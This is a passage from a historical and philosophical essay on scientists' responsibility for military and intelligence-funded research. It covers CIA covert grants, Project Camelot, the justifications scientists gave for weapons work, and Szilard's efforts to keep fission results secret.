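Many of the grants had no obvious intelligence purpose, and some had none at all. The fund paid $500 for a study of how circumcision affected Turkish boys, and about $4,500 for a sociologist to revisit the suburb of Levittown, New York. Marks calls these "cover grants" because they existed to make the fund look legitimate. The psychologist H. J. Eysenck received $26,000 for work on motivation that officials admitted had no immediate relevance, and the fund could then take credit in its report for nine of his publications.

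Well-known grantees also helped officers reach other people. B. F. Skinner, the most famous behaviourist in the country, received $5,000 towards the costs of a book, though he later did not remember it. Officers could then phone Skinner with questions, or mention a recent conversation with him when they visited people they did not know. A CIA psychologist spent hours talking with the sociologist Erving Goffman about confidence men, whose work, like that of case officers, depends on false friendships.

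In 1960 the fund provided $15,000 to send ten psychologists to the Soviet Union through the American Psychological Association. Nine of them did not know that the CIA was involved, and officers were apparently able to question all ten when they returned. Price quotes a 1963 internal report in which an inspector wrote that the method "'buys a piece' of the specialist".

Rogers and Osgood insisted that the CIA never tried to influence their research. This fits the historian Wolfe's wider point about CIA patronage of culture in *Defending Cold War Science*, that the agency often left people alone and many of them believed in the cause anyway. Wolfe thinks that historians learn little from sorting Cold War projects into clean and dirty ones. But the CIA did not need to interfere, because it chose people who were already doing something it liked and could ask them questions afterwards.

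Price, following the historian Alfred McCoy, argues that the fund's studies of isolation, sleep and stress helped the CIA to write its 1963 interrogation manual, on which later interrogators based torture. The manual covers the same subjects and cites a few of the studies. The evidence that most of the others contributed is weaker, as Price partly concedes. An MKUltra veteran told Marks that the staff had expected ninety per cent of their work to fail.

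### What an unwitting researcher could foresee

Schulman's case shows most clearly how covert funding removes a researcher's control over how the work is used. He was a socialist who wanted to understand the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and the fund sent him to London and Paris to interview young Marxists who had fled. Monroe sat in on the research meetings and, as Schulman later realised, passed the data on. Schulman could have foreseen that historians, or even diplomats, might read his work, but not that a CIA officer was already using it to learn how to win over communist officials. He would have refused the money if he had known. He also could not warn the refugees, who had trusted him and would probably not have spoken to the CIA.

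Schulman still blamed himself for failing to question the source of the funding. When he proposed to use the material for a doctorate at Columbia, the sociologist Robert Lynd turned it down because any such study "had to be tainted by the CIA", but Schulman did not believe him. The Sherifs seem to have had less chance to discover the source, since Monroe told them that the money came from rich New York doctors and Texas millionaires who wanted a tax deduction.

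Not everyone would have acted differently. Webb thought that the news might have been "a matter of supreme indifference" to him in the 1950s. But he had visited Czechoslovakia to collect literature on a Soviet sleep machine, and he would have worried about suspicion falling on his Czech friends.

Even a scientist who knows the sponsor may not foresee how the work will be used. In 1961 the federal Bureau of Prisons invited Schein to describe to a group of wardens how the Chinese had broken down their prisoners. After the talk, the bureau's training director encouraged the wardens to try the same techniques. Schein later concluded that scientists should go on publishing but should spell out the possible misuses of their work.

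### Project Camelot

The Army, not the CIA, funded Project Camelot, which was not secret, through the Special Operations Research Office (SORO), run by American University in Washington. *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) describes the project's aim as building a model that could predict when a society would break down into violence and what the Army might do to prevent it. The planners expected to spend four to six million dollars over three or four years. They wanted to study 21 past conflicts, then five countries that looked close to revolution, and finally test the model on one more country.

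The scholars who joined thought they were making American policy less violent. The sociologist Jessie Bernard believed that people could use peaceful means to reach the goals they sought through violence. Robert Boguslaw, another sociologist on the project, called it an attempt to find "nonmilitary and nonviolent solutions to international problems". Rohde thinks they were sincere. However, the Army wrote in its task statement that the purpose was to help it plan "advisory and assistance operations in developing nations". If the model had worked, the Army would have decided what to do with the predictions.

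In the spring of 1965 Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, went to Chile and agreed to sound out scholars there on behalf of Project Camelot. He told them that the National Science Foundation was funding it. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who was also in Chile and had recently turned down an invitation to join Camelot, showed Chilean colleagues his copy of the task statement, which named the Army as the sponsor. Newspapers on the left and the right denounced a Pentagon plot, and a committee of the Chamber of Deputies announced an investigation. The American ambassador, who had heard nothing about the project, sent an angry cable to Washington. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled Camelot on 8 July, before its researchers had collected any data.

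Rohde argues that the project was cancelled mainly because the State Department resented the Pentagon's growing role in foreign policy, and that the scholars' ethics had little to do with it. The Pentagon had more than $20 million for social research in 1965, while the State Department's intelligence bureau had $125,000. The row in Chile gave diplomats a chance to challenge the Pentagon, and one of them almost certainly leaked the story to the press.

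Camelot is one of the few cases in which a scientist helped to stop a large project. Galtung foresaw a use he disliked and had a document that proved who the sponsor was. The effect did not last. On 9 July, the day after the cancellation, the Army gave SORO a new task, "Measurement of Predisposing Factors for Communist Inspired Insurgency", and told its staff to divide the work into small studies whose descriptions stressed a "limited objective". In August Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, ordered the services to classify documents that implied American involvement in another country's internal conflicts, and suggested doing work abroad through subcontractors. Galtung had been able to expose Camelot because it was unclassified, so Brown's order made similar projects harder to expose.

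President Johnson also told the State Department to make sure that such research was proper. The department set up a council that reviewed 284 government projects in its first two years and refused six. It asked whether a study might embarrass the United States, and often required more secrecy as a condition of approval. Grants to universities were exempt.

Historians disagree about how Camelot affected social science. Mark Solovey argues that the scandal began an "epistemological revolution", in which scholars came to doubt that research for the state could be objective. Rohde finds little evidence of such a revolution at the time. At a meeting of anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists in December 1965, the panel "demolished" an audience member who suggested that military sponsorship might raise ethical problems. The sociologist William Goode said that he would gladly give ten years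 of his life to Camelot. Many scholars were angrier with the State Department, whose reviews they saw as censorship.

Few critics went as far as their later reputation suggests. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins thought that strategic research made scholars servants of the state, yet he opposed a binding code of ethics. Galtung rejected the idea that the American army was a force for progress, but saw "nothing wrong in general" with defence money for research. Dale Johnson, an American sociologist, had a more practical grievance, because Chile's Chamber of Deputies denounced his study of Chilean industrialists as espionage although it had nothing to do with Camelot. Rohde's account is persuasive for 1965 and 1966. The change Solovey describes may have come later, when the Vietnam War and the CIA scandals had given scholars more to be angry about.

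### The exposures and what continued

In 1966 the magazine *Ramparts* reported that a Michigan State University project in Vietnam had given cover to CIA officers. People at other universities began to ask about their own contracts. In May, under pressure from students and faculty, Stanford admitted that the CIA had been paying its electronics laboratories for eight years to study electronic communications and surveillance. According to Leslie, Frederick Terman, who had built up engineering at Stanford, replied that academic freedom included the freedom to do classified research. He added that Harvard banned classified research but let its professors do it as consultants. William Rambo, who ran the laboratories, could not see what was so secret, since virtually all the faculty and a third of the students there had security clearances.

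In February 1967, *Ramparts* reported that the CIA had secretly financed the National Student Association for 15 years. Reporters then traced other payments through foundations' tax files, which were public records, as TIME's *Pandora's Cashbox* notes. A determined grantee could perhaps have done the same, but hardly anyone had a reason to look.

Johnson ordered federal agencies to stop covertly funding American educational and voluntary organisations. According to a review published by the CIA, every president from Truman to Johnson had approved the agency's support for private anti-communist groups.

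The order applied to organisations, and the agency went on working with individuals. In 1976 the Church Committee found that it was using several hundred academics at more than 100 American institutions. They provided leads, made introductions, collected intelligence abroad and wrote material whose sponsorship the agency concealed. At most of those institutions, only the academics involved knew about the arrangement. The Human Ecology Fund had also escaped exposure in the scandal of 1967. *Damage Control* documents how its researchers and CIA officers lied to reporters about it for years, and Marks had to sue to get the files released. In 1977 the CIA notified 80 institutions, including 44 colleges and universities, that they had taken part in its research on behaviour.

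Harvard responded to the Senate's findings by requiring professors to tell the university, but not the public, about CIA grants. In 1985 an informant brought Harvard's student newspaper documents about Nadav Safran, the director of the university's Center for Middle Eastern Studies. Hu and Jain report in *Controversy Erupts Over Professors' Ties to the CIA* that Safran had taken more than $150,000 from the agency for a book, and further money for a conference to which he had invited scholars and diplomats from around the world.

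## The arguments scientists gave for taking part

Most scientists who worked for military sponsors knew they were doing so, unlike Jay Schulman, who worked for the CIA without knowing it. Many later explained their reasons in lectures, letters and memoirs. Six arguments come up most often, and scientists tended to use several together, although some of the arguments are hard to reconcile.

### A just cause and a deterrent

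Victor Weisskopf, a refugee physicist from Vienna, joined the atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb and was grateful to the United States for taking him in. He wrote in a memoir quoted by Bridger that he could not see how he could have refused. Hardly any scientists objected to building the bomb until Germany had lost the war.

After 1945 the Soviet Union took Germany's place in this argument, and scientists added that building nuclear weapons prevents war through deterrence, because nobody will attack a country that can retaliate with them. *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that Edward Teller, the Hungarian-born physicist who campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, insisted he had worked on bombs only to avoid nuclear war. He was still defending the hydrogen bomb in a late essay, according to Physics World.

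Even scientists who disliked the weapons could accept this argument. They could wish that hydrogen bombs were impossible and still think it would be worse if only Stalin had them. Dissent's *Arms and the Man*, an essay about scientists in the Cold War, asks whether weapons research was not the lesser evil if the survival of civilisation was at stake.

However, the work sometimes continued after the scientists' original reason for doing it was gone. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition in which he and about sixty other scientists in Chicago pointed out that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on the United States. Scientists at Los Alamos kept working, and the Army dropped the bombs on Japan. The purpose of the work could also change to one that scientists had not agreed to when they joined. Bridger describes how the young physicists of the Jason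 group first studied ways to enforce a test ban, to help prevent a nuclear war, and later studied ways to defeat guerrillas in the jungles of Vietnam.

Defenders can reply that people have to act on what they know, and that nobody at Los Alamos in 1943 knew how far the Germans had got. This is a good reason for joining, but a much weaker one for staying after the facts have changed. Deterrence is harder to judge because there was only one Cold War, and the superpowers may have avoided a nuclear war by luck. Even a firm believer in deterrence has to decide how many weapons are enough, and many veterans of the wartime project thought the hydrogen bomb unnecessary.

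### "It would be built anyway"

Teller also thought that technical progress was inevitable and that it was therefore better for the United States to have the hydrogen bomb first. His friend Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian-born physicist, wrote that powerful weapons will "always be developed soon after it is clear that they can be". He thought someone would have invented the hydrogen bomb by 1960 even without Teller.

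People who argue this way often confuse the claim that another country will build the weapon with the claim that another scientist will take the job. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the first American one, so a rival country was clearly able to build it. That does not prove that the Soviets would have gone ahead if the Americans had held back, and it does not show how easily an American laboratory could have replaced one of its physicists.

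Even if the weapon was inevitable, Wigner's dates also leave more room for individual influence over its timing than he seems to have intended. The Americans tested their device in 1952. If it would otherwise have arrived "by 1960", Teller may have brought it forward by as much as eight years, a long time in an arms race.

### George and the chemical weapons laboratory

The best-known test of the claim that someone else will take the job comes from *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), a debate between J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams. Smart defended utilitarianism, the theory that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong, and Williams attacked it.

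In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his attack on the theory, Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and cannot find work, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will certainly go to someone with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research more eagerly.

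A utilitarian has to say that George should take the job, and that this is obviously right, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this leaves out an important idea, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do rather than for what other people do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), a set of teaching notes, calls the doctrine that Williams rejects "negative responsibility". Under that doctrine, if George refused, he would be to blame for the extra work done by the eager chemist who took the job instead.

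Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, answers the older chemist without giving up on consequences. He accepts that "someone else will do it" may be true of a weapons scientist. (It may be true of a hired killer as well, which is why most people are suspicious of it.) But the total effect of taking a job includes much more than the work itself. Glover gives several examples:

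- A scientist who turns the job down can look for something more useful to do. The other candidates may not care how useful their work is.
- Taking the job makes weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues. Refusing on principle makes it a little less so, whereas a candidate who merely fails to get the job will just complain about the job market.
- Someone who has refused can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
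- A scientist who works on something they think is wrong may lose their self-respect, and people need some self-respect to behave well.

Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argues that the question "What if everyone did that?" stops helping once someone describes the act fully. If every chemist took a weapons job only when an equally good chemist would otherwise have taken it, the result would be no worse than if one chemist did.

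Williams had already considered side effects like these and doubted that they would change the utilitarian answer. George is not a public figure, so he would hardly set an example, and other chemists have probably made up their minds. His guilt cannot count for much either, because a utilitarian who thinks he did the right thing must regard the guilt as irrational. Glover nearly agrees about the hardest cases. He admits that if only consequences matter, a scientist in roughly George's situation, obscure and with a large family and no other prospects, might not have a good enough reason to refuse.

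Williams's appeal to integrity may therefore be George's best reason for saying no. It gives him a reason to end his own part in the work even if refusing would have no effect on the weapons. Whether refusing would have an effect is a separate question. Williams settles it by stipulating that someone more eager is certain to replace George, but real scientists do not have that information.

### How much a refusal changes: an invented example

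Suppose that George would finish a piece of weapons research in 24 months. If he refuses and the laboratory finds nobody else, its existing staff will need 48 months. If it does find a replacement, that person starts late and may work faster or slower than George. Let *p* be the chance of finding a replacement, *d* the months it takes to hire one, and *z* the replacement's speed compared with George's, which stands in for zeal. On average, George's refusal delays the research by this many months:

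*p* × (*d* + 24/*z* − 24) + (1 − *p*) × 24

| Situation | Chance of replacement | Months to hire | Replacement's speed (George = 1) | Average delay from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement certain and keener, as in Williams's story | 100% | 1 | 1.2 | −3 months |
| Keener, but less certain | 95% | 3 | 1.2 | about a week |
| No keener than George | 95% | 3 | 1.0 | 4 months |
| George has a rare skill | 50% | 9 | 0.8 | 19.5 months |

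In Williams's version, the eager chemist starts a month late but needs only 20 months, so he finishes three months before George would have done, and George's refusal speeds up the research. But a small chance of finding no replacement can cancel such a gain. In the next row, the research finishes one month early 95 times out of 100 and two years late the other five times, when nobody is found, so refusing slightly delays it on average. If the chance of finding nobody fell below 4 per cent, refusing would again speed it up on average.

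The chance that George would be replaced also depends on what other scientists do. Suppose three other chemists could fill his post, and each decides independently and is 63 per cent likely to accept. The laboratory then has about a 95 per cent chance of hiring at least one. If refusing becomes respectable and each is only 20 per cent likely to accept, the chance falls to 49 per cent. If the search takes three months and the replacement works at George's speed, the average delay rises from 4 months to about 14. A spiral, as Glover calls it, could work this way, with some people's refusals making others more likely to refuse.

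A delay may do some good if a war ends or governments sign a treaty in the meantime, but it may do harm if the weapon would have deterred an attack. The main difficulty for someone in George's position, though, is that the numbers are guesses, and George's come from the man offering him the job.

### "Knowledge is neutral"

Stanislaw Ulam, the mathematician who worked with Teller on the hydrogen bomb, thought it could not be immoral "to try to calculate physical phenomena". He pointed out that even pure mathematics can have terrible consequences, presumably meaning that if this were a reason to stop, nobody could do any mathematics. George Harrison, the dean of science at MIT, told readers of *Physics Today* in 1956 that there was "no such thing as a bad fact", provided it was true.

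Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on high pressures, defended the view that scientists should not have to answer for what society does with their results. In an essay published in 1947 and again in 1948, he argued that understanding nature demands everything a person has, so scientists must be free of any handicap. This responsibility would be a serious handicap, and society did not impose it on people in other kinds of work. *Time* magazine printed a blunter remark of his: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there" (quoted in Jalloh, 2024, *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*).

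Robert Oppenheimer, Bridgman's former student, was much more troubled by the bomb but came to a similar conclusion about research. In *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), a lecture he gave in 1947, he argued that no scientist can work out what a study will eventually do for other people, except that sound work will produce knowledge. He did not object to scientists taking responsibility for the results, but he thought such efforts had achieved very little and always would. He believed a scientist's real responsibility was to do good science and tell people the truth about it, though he added that it would be naive to expect this to prevent anyone from misusing science.

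Ulam's version of the argument is the easiest to answer. Even if a fact is neutral, finding it out for somebody is an act. Ulam's task was to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, and, as Bridger observes, the purpose of the calculation was clear.

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) challenges Bridgman's more careful version. She begins with two ordinary ways people can be to blame for something they did not intend. They are reckless if they knowingly take an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. For example, someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer without thinking about how to control the fire is negligent when it spreads. If they had thought about it and lit the fire anyway, they would be reckless.

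Bridgman would have to explain why scientists are exempt from this. Some jobs do carry exemptions. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, but that is acceptable only because other people in the legal system have the job of uncovering them. Nobody has a matching job in science, and outsiders could do it properly only if they followed research at every stage and had the power to change it, which would destroy the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. Douglas also denies that knowledge is always worth the harm done to get it, since no one would let scientists test chemicals on children, however much they might learn. She concludes only that scientists have to weigh the risks like everyone else, not that any particular research should be forbidden.

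Jalloh defends Bridgman by reading him more narrowly. In this reading, moral and political values have no place inside scientific work, but a scientist is also a citizen and may choose to take on other responsibilities. Bridgman objected to society imposing them. His actions fit this reading. In 1942 he told Oppenheimer that he wanted a more demanding war job, and he later measured how uranium and plutonium behave under very high pressure. Such measurements contributed to the design of implosion bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. In 1955 he signed Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto warning of the dangers of hydrogen bombs.

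Jalloh makes Bridgman look more consistent, but also makes Bridgman's argument harder to use as an excuse. If a scientist chooses to join a war project as a citizen, he has to answer for that choice as a citizen, even if his scientific work was only measurement. Bridgman seems to have been uncomfortable about this. When he won the Nobel Prize, he played down rumours that he had worked on the atomic bomb and described his war work as tests on steel for armour plate.

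The concepts of recklessness and negligence are harder to apply to people who design weapons. Douglas praises the physicist Hans Bethe for checking, before the first atomic test, whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. He found that it could not. This was responsible, and only someone on the project could have done it. But Bethe was guarding against an accident. When a bomb destroys a city, it is working as planned, so its designers can't describe the destruction as a side effect they failed to foresee. They can only argue that the risk was reasonable, which again depends on deterrence and the justice of the cause.

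According to *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (Douglas, 2021), recent statements of scientists' duties tend to reflect Douglas's view that social responsibility comes with the freedom to do research, whereas for most of the late twentieth century people saw the two as opposed.

### What a scientist could foresee

Physicists at a weapons laboratory knew what they were making, but not when the government would use it or on whom. Someone who sells a gun to an angry customer faces about the same uncertainty.

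Whether scientists doing basic research could have foreseen its military use depends heavily on the date. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* recounts that Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, saw that it might lead to a bomb, and kept it secret. In the same year Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". It would be harsh to call an ordinary nuclear physicist negligent for missing what Rutherford missed. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. By the spring of 1939, according to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret*, one group of physicists expected nuclear weapons of unprecedented power and was trying to restrict what colleagues published. The same sort of experiment had become much more dangerous in a few months, and anyone who followed the journals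 could have known it.

This fits Douglas's test, which compares a scientist with a reasonable colleague in the same field. She thinks the comparison is easier to make in science than in most of life, because scientists constantly discuss what their results might lead to. The philosopher John Forge thinks scientists can be responsible even for outcomes they neither intended nor foresaw, if general norms should have led them to look.

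By the 1950s, any American scientist could be expected to know that armed forces pay for research because they hope to use it. Professors could realise that their work might have a military use without knowing which one, and some could have looked up the particular use, as the Stanford students did. Forge's approach therefore makes it harder for a professor with a Navy contract to plead complete surprise, but it does not make the professor as responsible as a bomb designer. Knowing that the Navy might find the work useful is very vague foresight, and the same could be said of almost everything the Navy paid for, including a great deal that led to no weapon.

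In his lecture, Oppenheimer claimed that no one can evaluate what research will produce, but he also predicted that science would supply new instruments of destruction, as it had in the last war. He could foresee new weapons without knowing which experiment would lead to them. Scientists in that position cannot do much about a single paper, but they can still think about whom they work for and what they keep secret.

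### "The money was military, but the science was mine"

Many professors with military grants felt no need to defend weapons, because they did not think they were working on any. In the same lecture Oppenheimer called the new programme of giant particle accelerators a superb example of technology repaying its debt to basic science. The government was subsidising the programme mainly through the Atomic Energy Commission and the Office of Naval Research.

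There is a good case for this view, because the physicists chose their own questions and published their results, which Soviet physicists could read as easily as the navy could. The country got better physics, and the money might otherwise have been spent on something worse.

Even when scientists chose their topics freely, a military office may have selected the work for its expected use, as with the Stanford contracts. According to *Arms and the Man*, laboratories had also come to depend on defence money, though nobody had bribed scientists to do weapons research. Military agencies directly or indirectly subsidised most jobs in science, so if scientists refused military work in large numbers, they would have to leave science altogether. Accepting money for harmless work could therefore make it harder to turn down other work later.

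Bridgman saw this danger too, though he came from the opposite side politically. He was the leading defender of the view that scientists are not responsible for how their research is used, but he had worried since the 1930s that relying on government money would make them lose their independence, and he doubted that they would control their own work for long.

A professor could reply that all patrons have aims, and that a foundation or a company would also have favoured some topics over others. This is true, and a fair answer to anyone who thinks military money automatically corrupts research. But it only concerns the choice of topics, and a physicist with complete freedom in the laboratory might still have no influence over who uses the results.

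### "Those inside can moderate policy"

Some scientists took part because they wanted to change government policy. Officials listen to people who know the secrets and have helped with the work, and an outsider who calls for a test ban can't easily answer a general who says the Soviets would cheat. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Bethe and the Columbia physicist I. I. Rabi used their new positions as presidential advisers to press Eisenhower for a ban on nuclear tests. Bridger sees the partial test ban of 1963 as the result of such efforts.

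Insiders can also turn a vague proposal into a practical one. Decades after the war, Teller decided that the Los Alamos scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and given President Truman a technical plan. Wellerstein points out that scientists had put enormous effort into making the bomb deadlier and none into making a demonstration workable. Only insiders could have done that work, so the case shows what they might achieve, even though they failed to do it.

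The usual objection is that advising changes the adviser more than it changes the institution. Advisers who want to be invited back learn which opinions are welcome, and secrecy stops them from appealing to the public when they are overruled. Their presence may also make a bad policy look well considered. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who opposed the Vietnam War, helped design an electronic barrier that he hoped would reduce the fighting, but military leaders used the work to escalate it.

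A scientist might instead try to moderate a project by working badly. Glover imagines someone who takes a chemical weapons job and does just enough to avoid being fired. He is sceptical because this means lying every day, and people who get used to lying in one part of their lives may find it hard to avoid lying in others.

Defenders of advising from the inside can answer that outside protesters often fail too, and that one success on nuclear testing might outweigh many failures. This is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else would do the work anyway. An adviser who thinks any competent physicist could do his job cannot also believe that his own presence makes a great difference, unless his judgement, rather than his technical skill, is hard to replace. That may have been true of a few advisers, but not of most people who ran calculations at a weapons laboratory.

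### "Elected governments should decide"

When Szilard asked Teller to support his petition in July 1945, Teller declined. He wrote that the "accident" of having worked out the bomb should not give scientists a voice in how to use it, and that the people as a whole had to take that responsibility. According to *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945), a report in Harvard's student newspaper, Bridgman made a similar argument at a public meeting that October. He placed responsibility for the bomb on the government and the people who had called for it, "not upon the scientist".

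The argument that scientists should not decide weapons policy is probably the most respectable of the six. Physicists are experts on nuclei, and nobody elected them to make foreign policy. If they could block any weapon they disliked, a few hundred people would have a veto over the defence of a democracy, and they might be wrong. A 1957 Physics Today article included a warning that scientists with accurate facts may still make mistaken moral judgements. Oppenheimer complained that scientists sometimes used "responsibility" as a cover for interfering in matters they knew nothing about.

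The public had not called for the atomic bomb in any ordinary sense, because they had never heard of it. The idea came from physicists. In 1939 Szilard enlisted Einstein and others in a race to build the bomb before Hitler did, and Oppenheimer admitted that physicists felt responsible for suggesting atomic weapons as well as for making them. Secrecy also kept voters from judging the project before Hiroshima.

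Teller understood this problem better than Bridgman did. He told Szilard that people could take responsibility only if they had the facts, and that lifting the secrecy was the one cause he felt entitled to work for. But he also thought the public had to learn that another war would be fatal, and that using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing" for that purpose. This meant the public would decide about the weapon only after someone had used it.

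Refusing to work on a weapon is also different from vetoing it. A chemist who turns down a job leaves the government free to hire another. Refusals would amount to a veto only if the government could not replace the scientists, so anyone who thinks the weapon will be built anyway has no reason to fear a veto. Supporters of the democratic argument can fairly reply that an organised boycott by a whole profession would be different. Such a boycott would put pressure on an elected government, but so do many other things that democracies permit.

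Teller eventually changed his mind about part of this. In his memoirs, he wrote that Szilard had been right that the bomb's makers bore a special responsibility, but he also agreed with Oppenheimer that they had not known enough about politics to have a valid opinion. By then he thought scientists should show what is possible, publish it as fully as they can, and share the decisions with everyone else.

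### Reasons held beforehand and reasons found later

One reason Weisskopf joined the bomb project was his fear of a German bomb. As he came to understand how destructive the bomb would be, he and some of his colleagues secretly hoped that it would prove impossible to build. Then the daily work absorbed them, "any misgivings that we had at the start began to fade", and finishing the job became their main aim.

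When Germany surrendered in May 1945, Weisskopf's original reason for working on the bomb disappeared, but the work continued almost unchanged. Bridger names Joseph Rotblat as the one physicist who objected to continuing. Weisskopf wrote in 1991 that he had often been disappointed that "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind". He had stopped looking for a reason to stay because he was busy and the remaining problems were interesting.

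Teller, by contrast, did find reasons later. In July 1945 he wrote to Szilard, "I worked because the problems interested me." He added that a sense of duty might have kept him out of such work but could never have pushed him into it against his inclinations. In his memoirs, more than fifty years later, he described releasing the bomb's power as "our job as scientists" and said this had become clearer when he learned how much progress the Soviet Union had made. He could not have had that reason when he wrote to Szilard. Later in life he also occasionally claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, which is hard to reconcile with the letter.

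A justification that a scientist thinks of later can still be a good one. If the hydrogen bomb prevented a war, it did so whether Teller built it out of duty or curiosity. Good motives also do not settle who is responsible for the results. In *Physics in my Generation*, the physicist Max Born thought the motives of the people who developed the bomb were beyond reproach, but he still wanted to know how far scientists shared the responsibility. Timing does affect how much to believe a scientist's own account, since a letter from 1945 is better evidence of what someone thought that year than a memoir is. Scientists' actions after a stated reason no longer applied are also useful evidence, because people who really depended on that reason should at least have considered leaving.

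### Which arguments cases can test

Some of these disagreements are about values, and history cannot resolve them. They include how much a scientist should care about knowledge compared with the people it might hurt, whether a just cause can excuse a terrible weapon, how far citizens should defer to an elected government, and whether George's integrity matters more than slightly delaying chemical weapons research.

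The claim that a weapon would be built anyway is mostly empirical. It implies that refusals don't change what gets built or when, so we can test it by looking at what happened to projects after scientists turned them down. The claim that insiders moderate policy is also empirical, and we can test it by checking whether governments did anything differently because of their advice. If a scientist says nobody could have foreseen a use, letters and papers from the time may show whether colleagues did foresee it. Contract files can show how far a professor's research was really the professor's own.

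The argument from democracy rests on a value, but it also assumes that voters and their representatives knew enough to decide, and before Hiroshima most of them did not. The deterrence argument is the hardest to test, even though it is a claim about cause and effect, because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without the weapons. Historians can check smaller parts of it, such as whether the enemy was building the same weapon. Germany, for example, turned out to be far from having an atomic bomb.

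## Withholding results from publication

A scientist who finds something dangerous can decide not to publish it. This seems to give the scientist the most complete control possible, since nobody else can use a result they don't know about. Norbert Wiener's refusal to send a paper to a missile engineer was more limited, because it withdrew only his own help.

Secrecy is hard to maintain. Everyone able to find the result has to keep quiet, because a single paper would make it public. Their silence can also reveal the secret if the best-known people in a field all stop publishing at once. And someone has to decide when the secrecy ends, or it may outlast the reason for it.

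### Szilard's pact

After Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in Physics Today that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

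News that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus reached New York in January 1939. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it safer to assume one would happen.

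On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. He warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", but he did not ask Joliot to do anything. He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back papers, and that he would cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that probably every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

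The Columbia group had found the same thing independently and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask for a delay. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

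The plan dealt sensibly with the fear of losing credit, and it won more support than one might expect. Two prominent British physicists backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A rival group in Washington promised to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing.

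Joliot refused. The French cable called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard cabled back that these were delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect. Joliot answered that he preferred to publish, and on 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

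Later that month, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the principle of a pact, but that it had to cover every laboratory able to work on the question. He added that newspapers and journals had already explained how much energy fission might release, and said these were his only reasons. Weart, drawing on the team's later recollections, gives other reasons. The French feared that competitors would overtake them and that they would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. They also knew of the pact only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written.

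Joliot was right that a pact had to include the physicists who understood fission, and Szilard's left out those in Germany and the Soviet Union. But the French paper made matters worse. After it appeared on 22 April, a British physicist decided to warn his government about uranium, and German physicists wrote to theirs. Soviet physicists may have done the same. Even if the pact could not have kept the secret for years, a delay of several months would have been useful in 1939.

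### The review committee of 1940

When war began in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to print work on it. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to act on secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists not to publish, since they had not yet made their names and would lose the most by withholding their results. In April 1940 Admiral Harold Bowen, who later ran the Navy's research office, suggested that the scientists censor themselves, with no action by the government.

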